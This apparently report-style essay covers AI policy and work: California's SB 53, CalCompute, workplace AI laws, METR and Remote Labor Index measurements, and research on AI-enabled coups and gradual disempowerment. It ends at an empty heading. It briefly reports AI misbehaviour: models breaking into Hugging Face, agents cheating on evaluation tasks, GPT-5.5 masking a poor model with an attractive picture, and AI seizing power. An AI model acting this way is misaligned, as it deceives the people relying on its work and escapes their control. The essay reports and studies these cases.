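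Few people qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections. A "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes an AI company's recruiters and sales staff, as well as everyone at firms that merely use AI. Legislators also removed contractors late in the process. The law protects only a narrow range of disclosures, too. For example, it would not protect an employee who revealed that a company was planning a product to replace millions of call-centre workers.

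California law already protected employees who report lawbreaking. SB 53 keeps that protection and also protects safety staff who report a serious danger, even if no law has been broken. This helps a small group of workers, and it probably would not have happened so soon without concern about catastrophic risk.

These employees could also matter to everyone else, because much of the act's enforcement depends on them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that compliance will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about covered employees' reports, which should show whether anyone uses the protection.

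In November 2026, California used older laws to sue OpenAI, a frontier developer, over its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, which the state could have brought without SB 53. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the Attorney General wants the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. By comparison, the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that could face it. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million.

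### A public computer without a budget

CalCompute, a planned public cloud computing cluster, is the part of SB 53 that most directly addresses the concentration of power. Few organisations can afford the chips needed for advanced AI research, so researchers depend on a handful of companies for access. A publicly owned cluster, preferably within the University of California, would give some researchers an alternative.

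The act creates a 14-member consortium to design CalCompute. Three members are to come from labour organisations whose workers are affected by AI, alongside academics, technical experts and public-interest advocates. Their report, due by 1 January 2027, must cover costs and governance, ways to strengthen the state's technology workforce, and how CalCompute could prioritise existing public-sector staff. The consortium then dissolves. Its three labour seats would give unions no say over how employers use AI.

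The CalCompute provisions take effect only once the legislature appropriates funds for them, and in May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the cluster, was still pressing lawmakers for the money. Funding the consortium would pay only for a design, and building the cluster would require another decision and a much larger sum.

California's public universities have started building AI infrastructure anyway, according to CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). The most advanced system, TritonGPT at UC San Diego, began about three years ago as a student project for the IT help desk, well before SB 53. Cal Poly San Luis Obispo paid for a data centre with a $3 million donation. About 20 community college districts and university campuses share computing power through an existing fibre network, and the community colleges want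 $21 million from the state next year for a more independent system.

The colleges want lower costs, control over data, and better information about how much water and electricity their AI uses. Public computing would therefore probably be growing in California without any law on catastrophic risk. CalCompute might still make it larger and better coordinated.

How far this shifts power is a separate question. The campuses run open-weight models that somebody else trained, so they depend less on any one supplier, but the same few companies still build the frontier models. The campuses also still buy from those companies. Cal State's contracts with OpenAI are worth roughly $56 million and run through 2029.

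### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Other laws on frontier models follow a similar pattern. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It applies only to large frontier developers, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, whereas SB 53 as enacted also places some duties on smaller ones. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An auditor who can inspect a company's safety practices is a stronger check than a document the company writes about itself. But an audit of catastrophic risk will not reveal how many jobs a product is replacing, or whether the company is using its position to shut out competitors.

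The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can meet them. The code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Mass unemployment is not one of them, though the code includes economic security and the concentration of power among further examples for developers to consider, which is more than SB 53 does. But the code largely leaves developers to judge whether their own growing power is a systemic risk, and they are unlikely to be strict about it.

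### Laws aimed at work

On 30 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". From July 2027, Californian employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire anyone. If they rely on one "primarily", a human must corroborate the decision with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the act doesn't define "primarily relies", which will probably lead to litigation. The labor commissioner, the state Attorney General and local prosecutors will enforce the act, because the bill gives workers no right to sue, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026).

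National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) describes two companion laws. Together with SB 53, they give workers the following:

| Law | Whom it binds | What it gives workers | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Protection for safety staff who report catastrophic dangers | January 2026 |
| AB 1883 | Employers that use AI surveillance | Ban on tools that infer emotions or collect neural data | January 2027 |
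| SB 951 | Employers making mass layoffs because of automation | Notice of which jobs and functions the employer is automating | January 2027 |
| SB 947 | Employers that use automated systems to discipline or fire | Human check, written notice, and a description of the data on request | July 2027 |

Although the work laws reach far more people than SB 53 does, they would do little about job loss from automation. SB 947 protects a warehouse worker whom an algorithm wrongly marks as absent, but a human manager can still decide to replace the entire warehouse staff with machines.

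SB 951 addresses that decision more directly by requiring more detail in notices that employers already had to give. The existing rules cover layoffs of 50 or more people within 30 days at sites with at least 75 workers, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*. Workers who lose their jobs to automation will learn that from the notices, and the state will publish summaries that researchers can use. But the notices will not cover cases where employers automate work instead of hiring.

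The EU's AI Act covers both catastrophic risk and the treatment of workers. It classifies AI systems for hiring and managing workers as "high-risk", and employers that use them must arrange human oversight and tell the affected workers beforehand. The European Commission proposed this classification in 2021, before ChatGPT and the extinction warnings, so they had little to do with these protections.

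Legislators have since postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, while enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began in August 2026. The main official reason for the delay was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, whereas the code for general-purpose models had been ready since the summer of 2025. Workers would therefore probably have had to wait the extra 16 months even without the rules on frontier models, although the different dates make it look as if catastrophic risk took priority over workers.

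### Allies or competitors

If laws on catastrophic risk crowd out laws on work, legislators who pass one should be less willing to pass the other. California is a good place to test this because it has tried both several times.

The two kinds of law had different sponsors. The California Legislature (2025) lists three for SB 53: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The first two campaign on AI safety, and the third campaigns for a guaranteed income and against concentrated corporate power, so one of the act's backers cared about economic power from the start. The California Federation of Labor Unions, whose affiliates have 2.3 million members, sponsored SB 947. Jerry McNerney wrote that bill, and Scott Wiener wrote SB 53.

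SB 53 and SB 7, the first version of the No Robo Bosses Act, had separate sponsors, but the legislature passed both in September 2025. SB 7 passed the Assembly by 45 votes to 17 and the Senate by 28 to 9, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to SB 7 and was also campaigning against "overregulating" the AI industry in general, so supporters of the two bills had a common opponent.

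Newsom then signed SB 53 and, two weeks later, vetoed SB 7, the worker bill. His stated reasons concerned SB 7 itself. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that he called its restrictions overly broad, objected to notices about "even the most innocuous tools", and wanted to see first how new privacy rules would work. The sequence would also fit a governor who limits how often he opposes business, but he signed a bill on companion chatbots the same day he vetoed SB 7, so SB 53 had not used up his willingness to regulate AI.

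The history of SB 53 also suggests a simpler explanation, which is that Newsom seems to have objected to the breadth of the first bills rather than their subjects. He vetoed a broad bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, in 2025. He then vetoed a broad bill on automated management in 2025 and signed a narrower one in 2026. The worker bill gained votes in the Assembly after SB 53 became law, passing by 53 to 14. It was one of 13 AI bills that Newsom signed in 2026, according to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). That makes it hard to argue that the state can pass only one kind of AI law.

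None of this shows that SB 53 helped the worker bills. The union federation returned with a new version of its bill a year after losing, and it probably would have done so without any law on catastrophic risk, because it had its own members and grievances.

A bill in Congress links the two subjects more closely. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on the day Newsom signed SB 53. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a Department of Energy programme for testing advanced AI systems, bar developers from releasing their most powerful models unless they took part, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. The programme would study the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control and scheming as well as "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition,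 and healthy labor markets".

The senators present this as a benefit for workers. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Blumenthal promises scrutiny of threats to labour markets, and Hawley says that labour protections must not come second to AI. But the bill gives workers no rights or money. It would require a yearly report to Congress on matters that include whether AI systems threaten competition in labour markets. It is unclear how the programme would determine this. A laboratory test can show that a model can do an accountant's tasks, but whether accountants lose their jobs depends on prices, employers and customers. The bill also calls for options that include nationalisation, which would take power from companies but concentrate it in the government.

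Hawley's concern about catastrophe does not seem to distract him from jobs. Five weeks later, he and Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make companies report each quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI (Axios, *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill*, 2025). That bill would produce the labour data that the testing bill could not. But Hawley is only one senator, and he might have been just as interested in layoffs if he had not worried about catastrophe. The testing bill was still a proposal in February 2026.

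### What voters want from these laws

Advocates often cite polls to argue that the two causes can share a coalition. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026. By 73% to 6%, they preferred a local data centre with rules for its AI systems to one without AI-specific rules. The proposed rules covered safety, security, transparency and extreme risks, and included job protections such as retraining.

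This result doesn't show whether the voters who chose the package wanted its job protections. If 43 of every 100 voters cared only about extreme risks and 30 cared only about retraining, all 73 would choose the package. The total would be the same if those two numbers were swapped, or if nobody cared about either issue and 73 voters simply liked the idea of rules.

The same problem affects the poll's most striking comparison. Support for banning a local data centre was 57% when the alternative was one without AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative came with the full package. The package lowered support for a ban by 19 points, but the poll cannot show how much each part contributed.

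Other questions in the poll cover extreme-risk rules separately. Voters preferred mandatory safeguards against bioweapons and loss of control to no regulation by 78% to 8%, so extreme-risk rules are evidently popular without job protections. We lack evidence that adding job protections would increase support, or that voters would accept one in place of the other.

An experiment could measure how extreme-risk rules and job protections each affect voters' opinion of a law by randomly giving voters a version with one, the other, both, or neither. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, use a similar method, called a conjoint experiment. They showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals and varied three features independently: whether the aim was innovation or safety, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules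 were national or international.

A proposal's aim had the largest effect on people's choices. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals that prioritised safety, roughly four times the difference that either of the other features made. This preference was about equally strong for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. But in the workplace, people had no clear preference between government rules and self-regulation by companies, which weakens the case that broad demand for safety will produce labour laws. The experiment also offered "safety" as a single option, so it does not separate fear of catastrophe from fear of losing a job.

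### Do the rules protect large companies?

A common objection to laws on frontier AI is that they help the large companies they regulate, which can afford lawyers, testers and paperwork more easily than start-ups can. If so, laws meant to prevent a catastrophe would concentrate power further.

SB 53 divides developers by computing power and then by revenue. A company that has never trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations has no duties under the act. A chip that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would need roughly 69 million hours to reach that threshold. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million, far more than most start-ups can afford. A small company that adapts somebody else's frontier model also appears to be exempt, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use.

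A company above the compute threshold but with revenue of $500 million or less must publish basic information about each model, report critical safety incidents, make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. Only developers with more revenue must also provide the framework, the risk summaries and the anonymous reporting channel, and only they face the act's civil penalties. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the total, so a large company cannot avoid these requirements by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

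The costs therefore fall mainly on the incumbents, so the simple version of the objection is wrong about SB 53, but a subtler version has more force. According to the act, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so complying adds little to their costs. A challenger whose revenue grows past $500 million must catch up with them all at once. An audit like those in Illinois also takes a larger share of income from a company with $600 million in revenue than from one with $60 billion, which could favour the very largest developers over their nearest rivals.

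The objection is stronger in Europe. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The resulting duties apply regardless of revenue, so a young company with little income could be subject to them. The effect on competition also depends on how much compliance costs, which the thresholds don't show. None of these laws requires developers to obtain a licence or limits who may hold a powerful model. Either measure would protect incumbents far more directly.

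Small businesses have had more reason to complain about the laws on work than about those on catastrophic risk, since a shop can use automated scheduling software without training a model. The Chamber of Commerce warned that SB 7 would make it harder and more expensive for smaller firms to use contractors, because it gave contractors the same protections as employees. SB 947 leaves out independent contractors, and SB 53 had dropped them from its whistleblower protection a year earlier.

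## Measuring what AI can do, and what that tells us about jobs

A legislator who wants to protect workers from automation needs to know which work AI can already do and how quickly that is changing. Some of the best evidence comes from organisations whose founders were worried about an AI catastrophe.

### From dangerous capabilities to ordinary work

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American non-profit that tests frontier models. Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, started it in 2022, and its mission is to develop scientific methods for assessing catastrophic risks, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* One danger it looks for is an AI system that can do AI research by itself, since such a system might improve its successors faster than people could check them. AI research consists largely of programming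 and running experiments, so to find out how close this danger is, METR has to measure how well AI does the work of software engineers. Those measurements are also relevant to engineers worried about their jobs.

METR (2026) says it studies programmers because their productivity with AI is "an important input to AI R&D acceleration". When METR published its first such study in July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison noted that this was a slightly different direction for the organization, which had until then contributed to the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their models.

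The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, addressed jobs more directly. In 2025, it and Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, launched a test of how well AI can do freelance work. Scale AI says the test should "help people track AI's impact on jobs", so any benefit to workers was at least partly intended.

### How a time horizon works

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It expresses an AI agent's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

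1. METR pays skilled people, who have about five years' relevant experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task.
2. An AI agent attempts the same task six times. A program scores the attempts, and staff check any that look like cheating.
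3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time, which means that the odds of success fall by the same factor whenever the task doubles in length. If *t* is the human time, *h* the horizon and *k* that factor, then

odds of success = *k*<sup>log₂(*h*/*t*)</sup>

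Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and *k* is 2. Its odds of success are 1 to 1, or 50%, on a two-hour task, 2 to 1, or 67%, on a one-hour task, and 4 to 1, or 80%, on a half-hour task. An employer who needs the agent to succeed four times out of five can therefore give it only tasks of half an hour or less, even though its horizon is two hours.

The original paper estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) recounts that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

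Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present newer evidence in METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

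METR gives three reasons why an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do anybody's day's work. First, the human times come from people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on her first day, and somebody who already knows the project would often be much faster. Second, the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and AI's abilities vary greatly between fields. Third, the tasks are tidier than most jobs, which involve dealing with other people and have no program to check whether the work is good. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks that the paper rated for messiness.

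The trend is also hard to extend into the future. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take a human rises from two minutes to 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extends METR's line to guess when AI will manage a month's work assumes that every doubling of the horizon is about equally hard.

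Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such projections with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that horizons on real work are much shorter than projected, and that the gap widened from June to October 2026. For someone wondering whether her job is safe this year, his comparison is more relevant than METR's chart, although it relies on figures that the companies chose to release.

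### Programmers with and without AI

METR has also tested whether AI makes people faster at their jobs. For the first trial, it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks they intended to do on their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, and they had substantially overestimated how much it would speed them up.

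METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. A negative number in the table means that AI saved time:

| Developers | Data from | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning members of that group | August 2025 onwards | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits | August 2025 onwards | −4% | −15% to +9% |

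Both later intervals include zero, so the second trial alone does not establish that AI saved time. METR still thinks AI probably did, and that it saved more time than the table shows, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants did not submit some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI, and one said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some people. It calls the results "only very weak evidence" of how much the benefit has grown.

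Even with a reliable figure, we would not know the effect on jobs. A programmer who needs 18% less time per task can finish about 22% more tasks in a week. Her employer might then cut staff, or start projects that used to be too expensive.

Employers and workers still learned something from the first trial that they probably would not have learned otherwise. Most data on AI and productivity comes from companies that sell AI tools, as the blog post *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026) complains, and a vendor would have had little reason to publish evidence of a slowdown. METR had no product to sell and needed a correct answer for its work on catastrophic risk.

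### Whole projects instead of tasks

The Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, covers a much wider range of work. Its 240 projects, described in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, include floor plans, animations and data analyses, and came from 358 freelancers on Upwork. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent passes if at least two of the three evaluators think that a reasonable client would find its work at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that the agent passes.

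The best agent at launch scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for three newer models: 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and 15.8%, or about one project in six, for Anthropic's Fable 5.

Part of this rise comes from giving the agents bigger budgets and feedback on their drafts. The first agents could spend up to $30 on a project. The default limit is now $50, and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. A second AI agent also criticises drafts until it approves them or the money runs out. The figures therefore don't isolate the improvement in the models. But an employer deciding whether to replace a freelancer would also use the best available set-up, so the newer figures are probably a better guide to the risk to workers.

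Time horizons did not fit these projects, because agents were no less likely to succeed on the ones that had taken people longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. In programming, the length of a task may predict fairly well whether AI can do it, but it would be a poor guide to which other occupations are at risk.

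The evaluators also had to look closely to find flaws. One brief asked for a redesigned bathroom, with a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered a poor model and an attractive picture made with an image generator. A client would notice the problem only by opening the model. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the rate human evaluators found. A firm that dismissed its designer would still need someone who could catch such flaws.

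The index leaves out physical work and work that requires direct contact with clients, such as tutoring or customer service, so it can't measure the loss of many common first jobs. An automation rate of 15.8% also doesn't mean that freelancers have lost 15.8% of their work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, finds that demand is shifting between services and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. That is good news for freelancers who can do such projects, but it may not help illustrators whose clients now use image generators. OpenAI also has an interest in presenting AI's effects on work as positive.

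Results also depend on whether partial success counts. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on their research institute's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models scored 65% on average, far above any automation rate on the Remote Labor Index. But this score is the share of a marking scheme they satisfied, whereas each freelance project in the Index passes or fails as a whole. A report with two-thirds of what a manager asked for may save her staff a day's work, but someone still has to finish it.

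### Usage data and a report for governments

Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in February 2025, tracks what people already use AI for. Anthropic's researchers sort conversations with its Claude models by occupational task, using the American government's database of the tasks in each job. They also distinguish automation, where the user hands over a task, from augmentation, where the user works on it with Claude. In the first edition, 43% of use was automation and 57% was augmentation. The data cover only Claude's users, and researchers can't tell from a conversation whether a colleague would otherwise have done the work.

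Labour economists have nevertheless found the index useful. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used it to identify the occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, and their payroll study found the declines among young workers in those occupations. Anthropic, whose founders were worried about catastrophe, has therefore contributed to knowledge about job loss. But other AI companies also have reasons to study their users, as OpenAI's work with Upwork shows, so such data would probably have become available without Anthropic, only later.

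The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, gives a broader summary to the governments that commissioned it at the Bletchley summit. The summit's organisers left mass automation to other bodies, but the report covers it. The 2025 edition has sections on labour-market risks and on market concentration, and the latter warns that many sectors could come to depend on a few companies' models and fail together. The 2026 edition notes little effect on overall employment so far, with signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations. It no longer has a separate section on market concentration. Neither edition recommends policies, so the report can help protect workers only if governments act on it.

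### What managers and voters do with the information

Information about automation could help workers if it made employers more careful. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. Each manager watched a two-minute video presenting evidence that AI displaces workers, evidence that it raises productivity, or neutral facts about AI companies, and then answered questions about their plans.

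The displacement video lowered managers' intention to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of the managers who saw the video scored below the control group's average, compared with half of the control group. If managers acted on these intentions, automation would slow.

But the same video, which told managers that AI replaces workers, lowered their staffing intentions by 0.2 standard deviations. They planned to employ fewer people, as well as use less AI, than they otherwise would have. This could cancel the benefit for young workers, who so far have been hurt mostly by a lack of hiring. The video did not change managers' willingness to argue for hiring or against layoffs.

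The experiment measured only people's intentions, minutes after they watched a video. The video also presented economists' research on jobs, so we can't tell whether a time horizon or an automation rate alone would have the same effect.

Voters could also use the information to demand retraining or income support. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, two political scientists, surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Some read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, others read the same forecast for 2030 or 2060, and a control group received no date. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that, across the three dated groups combined, worry about unemployment rose modestly, while support for retraining or a universal basic income barely moved. The university's account is inconsistent about which date raised worry, first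 crediting the shorter timelines and then saying that only 2060 had a significant effect, perhaps because people found it more believable.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect among 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read a fictitious politician's statement about AI and automation. A pessimistic statement, which described job losses and promised to protect workers, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64% in the control group.

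This did not lead to more political action. Overall, the statements tended to reduce engagement, and people who read an optimistic or balanced one were about three points less willing to sign a petition. Only around 3% of participants actually signed one.

The pessimistic statement may have had more effect than the forecast date because it came with a promise of protection, whereas a date gives people no idea what to ask for. But the two experiments also differed in many other ways. If this explanation is right, people who want these measurements to help workers will have to propose a policy alongside them, since publishing another doubling of the time horizon is unlikely to be enough.

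### Who has acted on the measurements

None of California's new laws on work uses a time horizon or an automation rate to decide when an employer has duties. No public budget or union agreement is known to rely on either measure. A labour ministry might find them hard to use. To plan retraining, it needs to know which occupations will shrink, where and when, and a time horizon measured mostly on programming tasks doesn't provide that information.

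The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* presents a tool that is meant to connect the measurements to people's lives. It takes the job cuts that companies attribute to AI, estimates the lost wages, and shows the cost per person in each American state on a card that people can share. Companies attributed more than 100,000 cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. But a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or automate work without saying so. The dashboard also can't count graduates whom nobody hired. It might still lead some voters to press for help, but the Center would need to show that it did.

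### Targets for developers, advertisements for employers

Measuring automation could also speed it up. Once a benchmark is well known, developers have a reason to improve their models on it, and Hong and colleagues note that companies sometimes train AI to the test. If the test consists of paid freelance work, this training makes AI better at replacing freelancers. METR and the Remote Labor Index team keep most of their tasks private, which makes it harder to train on the exact questions. But developers can still read that agents fail because they hand in incomplete files or amateurish designs, and work on those weaknesses.

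The Center for AI Safety also had one agent criticise another's work, found that this improved the results, and published the method. Commercial developers already had good reason to look for such improvements. OpenAI, for example, has its own test of professional work, GDPval, in which industry experts grade what the models produce. Safety organisations therefore probably speed up this progress only slightly, but the effect is bad for freelancers.

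The measurements may also persuade employers to automate. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that chief executives have radically changed their strategies because AI might eventually replace entire departments, and presents this as one way people have read METR's chart. The chart does not measure how many jobs AI can replace. Sydney Von Arx of METR has said that people are "reading too much into the graph", according to the journalist Derek Thompson.

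The managers' experiment is some evidence against this worry. The video about productivity gains had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers already thought well of AI, but it made managers whose teams rarely used AI about 0.2 standard deviations more willing to argue for it. The participants were mostly middle managers, though, and a chief executive who plans to close a department may respond differently to a chart showing AI's abilities doubling every few months.

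## Research on extreme power concentration and gradual loss of human influence

In the cases so far, existential-risk work affected workers or the distribution of power through something made for another purpose, such as a safety law or a test of AI's abilities. Some researchers in the field now study the loss of human influence directly. Tom Davidson, of the research institute Forethought, studied how fast AI might improve before turning to the danger that people will use it to stage a coup, according to the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025). The two subjects are closely related because if AI improves very fast, whoever controls the best system may soon be far ahead of everyone else.

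*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a coup carried out with AI would closely resemble the catastrophe that the field has long feared, in which people build a superhuman AI whose goals differ from theirs and it seizes power for itself. In a coup, the AI would instead seize power for a small group that controls it. Davidson and his co-authors consider the two dangers comparable in importance but think that coups get much less attention.

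Other researchers ask how people could lose their influence even if nobody tried to take it from them.

### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but mainly because these institutions cannot function without human labour and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

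In the economy, the dependence works through wages. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, a share that has been fairly stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. A barista earns money by serving coffee and spends it on things that other people make, so companies have a reason to produce what she wants. If AI did most of the work, she would lose her wages and companies would lose that reason. The economy might keep growing, but a growing share of its output would go to things like computing infrastructure rather than to her.

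In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments but have little say in what the economy produces. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is rich. Owning shares in AI companies might not protect people for long. The paper cites Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

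All this assumes that AI will be able to do nearly all the thinking people are paid to do. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. If some valuable tasks remain that AI can't do, people will keep some bargaining power. It is hard to tell from today's wages whether such tasks will remain, because in Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before full automation.

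However, one of their mechanisms could already be operating. They expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills once automation seems likely, well before it arrives. A firm that expects AI to do a junior accountant's work in five years has little reason to train one now. This would fit the weak hiring of young workers in American payroll records, but so would several other explanations, and the paper doesn't test this one.

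States also depend on their citizens, who pay taxes, fight in the army and staff the administration. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers has historically encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. They point to "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and are less answerable to their citizens. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies might also become less answerable to them. It would also need fewer police officers and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

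The comparison with oil states has exceptions. Norway earns a lot from oil and is still a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions are older than its oil industry. Pensioners do little paid work but have plenty of political influence because they vote. Rights can evidently outlast the state's dependence on its citizens, which helped to create those rights. But Norway's police and officials are still people, and pensioners live in countries that need their working neighbours' taxes, so we can't infer from either example what would happen in a state that needed almost nobody.

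The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to pass them on, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and spread much of what we read, this limit on destructive ideologies weakens. An early, harmless example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

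Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions may not keep each other in check. Voters can push the state to regulate companies, but companies can also influence voters and the state. A company that profits from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising to win favourable laws and public sympathy, much as tobacco companies did for decades, and then automate more.

In the paper's most uncomfortable example, a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, a policy that many advocates for workers support. People can then afford food and rent, but the government gains more power over them because they rely on it for money and it no longer needs their taxes. If the paper is right about the link between taxation and representation, a policy that helps people who lose their jobs in 2027 could leave them with less political influence later.

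Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment an existential risk because the loss of human influence could eventually become irreversible. They also say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not prevent it, and that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. In 2024, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed a related "accumulative" account of existential risk, in which smaller harms such as economic and political erosion weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. This resembles what other writers call a polycrisis, in which several crises make each other worse. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, could happen without a final shock, while everything appeared to run smoothly.

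The researcher Andrew Critch has estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. Such estimates are little more than guesses, because there is no historical record to check them against.

### How a small group could seize power

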